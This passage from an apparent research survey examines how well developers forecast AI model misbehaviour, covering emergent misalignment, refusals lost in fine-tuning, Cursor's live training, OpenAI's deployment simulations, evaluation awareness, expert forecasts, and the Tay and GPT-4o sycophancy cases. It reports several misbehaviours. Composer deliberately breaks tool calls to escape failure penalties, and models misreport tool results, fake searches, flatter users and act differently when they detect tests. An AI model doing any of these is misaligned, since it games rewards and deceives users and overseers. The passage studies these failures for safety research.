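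*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because when Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did.

The effect varies a great deal from model to model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

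Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For instance, if a model was deceptive in 40% of its answers before training and 70% afterwards, Δ is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The average Δ for each model ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, and had no clear relationship with model size. Models trained on correct answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

Some of this variation may come from how the experiment was done. Ministral also lost some general ability, so incompetence may explain part of its score. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual design untouched, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. Still, an assessor who had seen the result for one of these models could not have predicted the result for another.

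The choice of test questions also matters. After training on insecure code, the eight models' average rate of misaligned answers to eight of Betley's original questions was 0.00, so a developer who used only those questions would have concluded that nothing had changed. On the larger test, however, the models' score for discrimination rose by 0.18.

Ordinary data seem less likely to cause the problem. In OpenAI's experiments, visible misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written stories of villains and domination did not reliably produce the effect, although fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same stories did. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that bad behaviour spread further from tasks that a model had learned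 well than from tasks that were hard for it.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI removed almost all of the misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an equally quick recovery in an open-weight model that they had trained on risky financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Their model and data differed from OpenAI's, so this does not overturn the earlier result, but a developer who relies on a quick repair should check that it changed more than the style of the answers.

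Looking inside the model may give some warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though their behavioural tests still found no misalignment. This result is more encouraging than most of those for internal tools in the experiments on opacity, but the task was also easier, because the researchers could compare the model with an earlier version and already knew which feature to watch.

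### Safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

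The outcome depended on the data and the model, and partly on chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with typically changed by about 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. A company could therefore test a fine-tuned model, repeat the same training later, and get a noticeably less safe model.

Results also differ on which data are safe to train on. In Cao's experiments, training on school mathematics problems left most models' refusals intact. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the same problems in two models, one of which Cao and colleagues had also tested. Details of the training procedure probably explain the difference, so a list of approved datasets would give limited protection.

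The weakened models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier that separated the two using the original model's internal activity at the end of the request. It worked equally well on every fine-tuned version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The fine-tuned models differed from the original slightly later, just before the answer began, when their internal activity for harmful requests became more like that for harmless ones. An assessor who found that a model distinguished harmful requests internally could therefore be wrong to conclude that it would refuse them.

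### A new checkpoint every five hours

Fine-tuning usually finishes before a product goes on sale, so its developer has time to test the result. But Cursor keeps training Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code, while people use it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated sessions, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. Live training avoids two problems with these simulations. They imitate computers much better than they imitate the people using them. The model can also sometimes work out that a session is simulated and behave differently, as Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

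Each cycle has five steps:

1. Real users work with the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards. Keeping an edit might count in the model's favour, for example, and an irritated reply might count against it.
3. Its software calculates how to adjust all the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and makes the change.
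4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, it sends the checkpoint to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. The speed helps because the training method works best on data from the same version of the model that is learning. This resembles the retraining loop in performative prediction, since users may also adapt to each new version.

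In a comparison with real users, live training increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor had earlier used similar training for Tab, a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both percentages are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

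Live training also taught Composer two things Cursor did not want. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a "tool call" in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to write a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty for failing. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, a task with a 30% chance of success is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so Composer does better if the example is discarded and scores nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

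Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. This behaviour was harder to spot than the first because programmers often want such questions. But the reward kept pushing the model towards more of them, and the share of sessions with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. One of its test suites checks that the model does not edit code when the user has only asked a question, but a test like that cannot catch a model that edits too little.

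Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't done, and that each trick therefore alerts developers to a fault. This is plausible for faults that users can see, and both of these were harmless enough to fix afterwards. But the argument depends on the reward matching what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A programmer may keep an edit that has a hidden security flaw, and the system would then reward the flaw. Users' approval can also be a poor guide, as OpenAI found with a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

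### What a test of one checkpoint is worth

A test of one Composer checkpoint is direct evidence about a version that Cursor may replace the same day. Applying the result to the next version requires evidence that the update changed little. Most updates do change little, but small changes can add up. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of difficult prompts, and each update raises that rate by a fiftieth, to 5.1%, then 5.2%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the first update would add one failure to the expected 50, while chance alone often moves the count by seven. The increase would not stand out in any single comparison with the previous version. After 33 updates, which could fit in a week, the rate would be about 9.6%.

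Comparing every checkpoint with the same early version would reveal this, at least for behaviour that somebody measures. Rare failures are harder to detect. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes three million tests, and to repeat them for every checkpoint, a developer would have to run and grade 167 tests a second for the whole five hours.

Findings about a model's abilities will probably stay useful for longer than findings about its refusals. If testers find that a checkpoint can break into a well-defended network, its successors probably can too, because most real models in Harmon's study kept most of their abilities through further training. A finding that a model refuses to help with such an attack is less likely to last, since the refusals of more than half of Cao's models weakened after training on harmless data. Developers who can't repeat every test after each update should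 therefore repeat the refusal tests first.

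## Forecasts checked against outcomes

Cursor learns what a new checkpoint does once people are using it, but a regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale needs to know earlier. Recording forecasts and later comparing them with what happened is one way to find out how much anyone can know at that point. Researchers have scored forecasts of how often language models misbehave and of how fast AI improves.

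### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three counts each test only as a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request for instructions to make chlorine gas might produce 9,999 refusals and one recipe. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most requests have a tiny one, but a few have a much higher one, and much of the risk often comes from those few. The method uses a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst request will be in a far larger collection:

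1. Collect a test set of, say, 1,000 requests of the kind that users might send.
2. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each request. If the unwanted output is one particular sentence, the model's own word probabilities give p in a single calculation. Otherwise, testers have to sample many answers and count the bad ones.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
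4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high (1/1,000 for the top request, 10/1,000 for the tenth), and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to 1/n, where n is the number of requests that users will send, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. On this line, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the tenth-highest request in the test has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the highest has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or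 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Even if the developer saw no dangerous answers in the test, it should expect some user to find a request that gets one about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated this probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

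The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. These errors matter less than they may seem to, because most of the probabilities were tiny and the average gap between forecast and outcome was under two percentage points.

Small probabilities also add up over many requests. If users send 500,000 requests and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a recipe, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 tests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

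The method also gave useful warnings in more realistic tests. In one, the researchers counted a request as successful if Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. In another, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, to see whether any would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Where no prompt in the small test had made the model prefer the bad option, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

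All these outcomes came from the same collections of requests as the tests, so they show how well the method works for larger numbers of requests but not for different users. An attacker who learns from each refusal will soon send requests unlike any in the test set. The largest forecasts also covered only about 1,000 times as many requests as the tests, whereas companies' models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at that scale, but they have not checked this against outcomes.

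### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI has tried called deployment simulation. The researchers take recent conversations between users and the current model, remove names and other identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A language model grades each reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the share of bad replies with the forecast.

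Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the results of a web search. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some for the replays and some as the record of what happened. It covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

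The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the researchers registered them publicly before looking at the outcomes, whereas the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Across all three releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

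| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

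The forecast for tool results was a success. The rate tripled, and a developer who had assumed that the new model would behave like the old one would have missed the increase. The simulation also suggested that "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had carried out a search, had almost disappeared. Instead, the behaviour became three times as common. In ten million replies, OpenAI would have expected 170 cases and got 3,520.

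### How much better than the alternatives?

Williams and colleagues registered a comparison with a simple rule that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did. They scored each forecast by how surprising the actual count would be if the forecast were right. The simulation beat the simple rule in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, and the statistical test gave no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66).

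The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing safety test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses it only for forbidden content. The researchers converted its scores into forecasts by fitting a curve to earlier releases. The simulation did better in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers had fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmed.

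The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The headline results use the April forecasts. The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI could have used when deciding whether to release the model, did not clearly beat either alternative.

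The simulation looks better than the older test, Challenging Prompts, at predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the scores are 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10, so the gap depends heavily on one category. It is still fair to count them, because a test that records only zeros is a poor test. Among the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine times.

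For GPT-5.4, the simulation also estimated the rate better than the simple rule in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't use this to decide which forecast to trust, because nobody knows before release which categories will change. Looking only at categories that did change also puts the simple rule at a disadvantage, because it always predicts no change. The average score still understates how useful the simulation is, since the simple rule can never predict a rise. A developer could reasonably treat a large predicted rise as a reason to investigate, while keeping in mind that one predicted fall was badly wrong.

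To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were now the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation turned out to cause most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this. They made this diagnosis after seeing the outcomes, so only forecasts for later models can confirm it.

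Real rates also vary while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during this time, which may explain some of the variation. A forecast of one fixed rate will therefore be inaccurate even if the simulation is perfect.

### Behaviours nobody has named, and behaviours too rare to find

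A developer also wants to find bad behaviours that aren't on the list. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, so we can't infer much from it about how well the search would find rarer ones.

For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies (0.003%). They checked about 700,000 real conversations and found none. A behaviour occurring at that rate would appear 20 times on average in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The result therefore supports the prediction, assuming the search always recognises a new behaviour that appears at least ten times.

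Known behaviours can be measured at lower rates. OpenAI says that its simulations cannot be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. On a service with a billion messages a day, it would occur 5,000 times a day. To measure rarer behaviours, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskiest conversations and adjusting the estimated rate to correct for this. Jones's extrapolation could also help, if it holds for real conversations.

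### What old conversations leave out

A replay contains the things people asked the last model to do. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, people will ask for it only after the release. Sampling more old conversations does not solve this problem of emergent abilities. New tools, world events and changes in how people use the product can also lead to requests that the old conversations lack. The four models in the study came out within about seven months and had much in common, so Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to a model with very different abilities.

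The replays also stop after one reply. A user who gets a slightly more compliant answer may push further, and the harm may come ten messages later. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments only tested forecasts of the average rate of bad replies. The study left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of training on their data, so its results may not apply to them.

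Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. Replaying a session in which an agent edited a company's files requires those files as they were at the time, and letting an unreleased model work on the live system could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. To make the results realistic, the researchers gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that day, a database of past tool results and read-only access to live services.

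They tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using its coding agent, Codex. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had them all. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulated sessions look realistic when the simulator has all the aids. The researchers also used the simulator to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Scoring those forecasts against GPT-5.5's later behaviour would be a stronger test of the simulator than checking whether its sessions look real.

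### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't use this method on private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do worse 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

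Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments*, extended this to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the old conversations at about the right rate, although the models that originally took part in them did not have this habit. But the errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents as in the others. Most of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

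Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An auditor could therefore use public data to roughly check a chatbot's common faults. The method is not good enough for agents, or for faults that matter even at a rate of one in a million.

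### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness weakens any inference from tests to real use, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 5% of certain requests when it treats them as real, and to 0.1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%, which is a fourteenth of the real rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.35%.

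Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | SWE-bench (coding) |
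|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

Tests for scheming check for deception or sabotage in pursuit of a hidden aim, and tests for reward hacking check for cheating to get a better score. The model could identify almost all of these as tests, usually from plain clues such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". In real use, it wrongly suspected a test about one time in 19, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

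These rows measure different things. A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about whether it is being tested while it works. In SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the model never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. The 26.8% average for the scheming tests comes mostly from one test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied more than half of the samples and had a rate of 43.7%. The rate was zero in 8 of the 15 scheming tests. Evaluation awareness is therefore a serious problem for some tests and perhaps a minor one for others, so an auditor would need to measure it for each test.

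There is also some evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. A monitor rated how far metagaming had influenced the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, but 0.08 in real use. These ratings are one language model's judgement of another's reasoning, so suppressing the awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, is a more direct check.

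The close match between real and replayed conversations is unsurprising, since nearly all of the text in a replay is real. However, the researchers measured this match by having GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations. In a true forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might notice that they are not in its own style. The measurements also come from one model, and the last two rows count recognition only when the model wrote it down. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the rates could fall while awareness stays the same.

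### Human forecasts of AI progress

These methods need a finished model to test. Lawmakers often have to look years ahead, to models that nobody has trained yet, and for that they rely largely on expert judgement. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

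Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times. But both groups also gave low odds to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The questions are closely related, so the four errors are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, but all were underestimates.

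The forecasters also overestimated some technologies, expecting much faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the average individual was no more accurate than a rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. As in OpenAI's study, the no-change rule did well because most things don't change much in a few years, but it would have missed the Olympiad medal completely. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and any regulator who consults experts could easily do the same.

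The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Their accuracy is therefore little help in deciding whose views on the risk of human extinction by 2100 deserve extra weight.

People have done better when forecasting only a year ahead. At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 for a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%, up from 2% when the survey opened. Forecasts for two tests of machine-learning research and programming were also close. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was too low, at 62% against an outcome of 82%.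 Most of these people followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, so a typical panel of officials or academics might not have done as well.

Newer panels have continued to lag behind events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed several hundred experts and superforecasters since mid-2025. In April and May 2026, it asked about the longest software task that the best AI model can complete with 80% reliability, which the evaluation group METR measures by the hours a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which meant that more than four-fifths of the rise the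 experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

### The fine print of a forecast

Forecasts about mathematics are a clearer example, and they also show how a question's wording can affect the forecasts' scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports LEAP's forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 20% that by 2030 AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one.

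OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A week before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

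LEAP's question is still open, however, because the Clay Institute accepts a solution only if it was published at least two years earlier. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed, gave a probability of only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, and 40% for 2030. The 2% will probably score very well, although AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work on its own and a journal to publish the proof, so the Riemann proof would not count. Anyone who uses such forecasts for early warning therefore needs to read the conditions carefully, as well as the probabilities.

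### From forecasting abilities to forecasting harm

Neither a capability threshold nor a correct forecast of an ability shows how likely harm is, because that also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets are defended. The 2025 survey suggests that real-world effects are harder to predict than test scores. Its respondents predicted most of the test scores well, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

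The survey questions closest to harm were about whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a probability of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. A common score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and lower scores are better. The three forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would score by answering 50% every time.

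Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. On the weapons question, many respondents doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. Their mistake was to overlook the other way to reach the higher rating, which was to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. The ratings also record what a company thinks its model could do, not whether the model has harmed anyone.

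There are few scored forecasts of harm itself, partly because it is hard to write a question that someone can settle. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. It received 327 forecasts from 67 people. To count, an attack had to use AI, be attributed to a state and cause significant disruption. This excluded attacks by criminal gangs and by states that nobody identified, even if they shut down a power grid.

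Questions about catastrophes take much longer to settle. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters judged that AI would more likely than not cause a major, deadly event by 2050. If no such event happens, the forecast can't receive a final score until 2050. Regulators who rely on it before then have no record of similar forecasts to check it against.

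OpenAI's simulations avoid this delay because real use supplies thousands of outcomes within weeks, but those outcomes are replies, not injuries. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 5.5 unsafe replies about self-harm or suicide per 100,000, and the actual rate was 3.7. Forecasting harm from either number would also require knowing how many of the people who received such replies acted on them.

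## Case reports: four failures of foresight

A case report starts with a known fault and works back to what the developer expected and tested, whereas OpenAI's simulations start with a model and forecast its faults. A case report can show in detail how a prediction went wrong.

A harm is unforeseen if the people responsible did not expect it, and unforeseeable if nobody could have expected it on the evidence available at the time. Whether a harm counts as either often depends on how precisely it is described. A shopkeeper who leaves the door unlocked overnight can foresee a theft, but not who will steal or what they will take. Foreseeing a theft is enough to decide whether to lock the door.

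### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay was supposed to get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt to each person. Microsoft had some reason for optimism, because a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users in China.

Before launching the chatbot Tay, Microsoft built filters, ran user studies with varied groups and stress-tested it, chiefly to make talking to it a good experience, according to the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Within a day, a group of users had found a way to make Tay post racist abuse. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how Tay began by repeating what people told it and ended up producing abuse of its own. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft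 suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned from its users, because Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe. Adaptive learning may explain the abuse, since Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from the people who were abusing it. But a chatbot can repeat a user's words without learning anything, so one that stopped learning before its launch could have failed in much the same way. The abuse that Tay composed itself is better evidence of learning, though some of it could have come from text used to train Tay before the launch.

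Microsoft accepted responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility, but argued that nobody can fully predict how people will misuse a system without learning from mistakes. The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) called the outcome "entirely predictable", and according to the news site Motherboard, Microsoft had overlooked how often people use Twitter for abuse.

The critics may be right that the kind of harm was predictable, even if Microsoft could not have foreseen the particular trick. XiaoIce was a weak precedent because its users behaved differently. Many turned to it when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Microsoft knew that the setting had changed, since it presented Tay as a test of whether such a chatbot would be as captivating in a very different culture. It could also have asked whether Americans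 would treat the chatbot worse. It did not foresee the harm, but it could have made a rough prediction, which would have justified a smaller launch.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it prominently. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT praised the hunger of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

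OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's responses with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

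Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 1.2 points to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer still leads by 1.8 points after one change and by 0.6 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and training starts to make flattery more likely.

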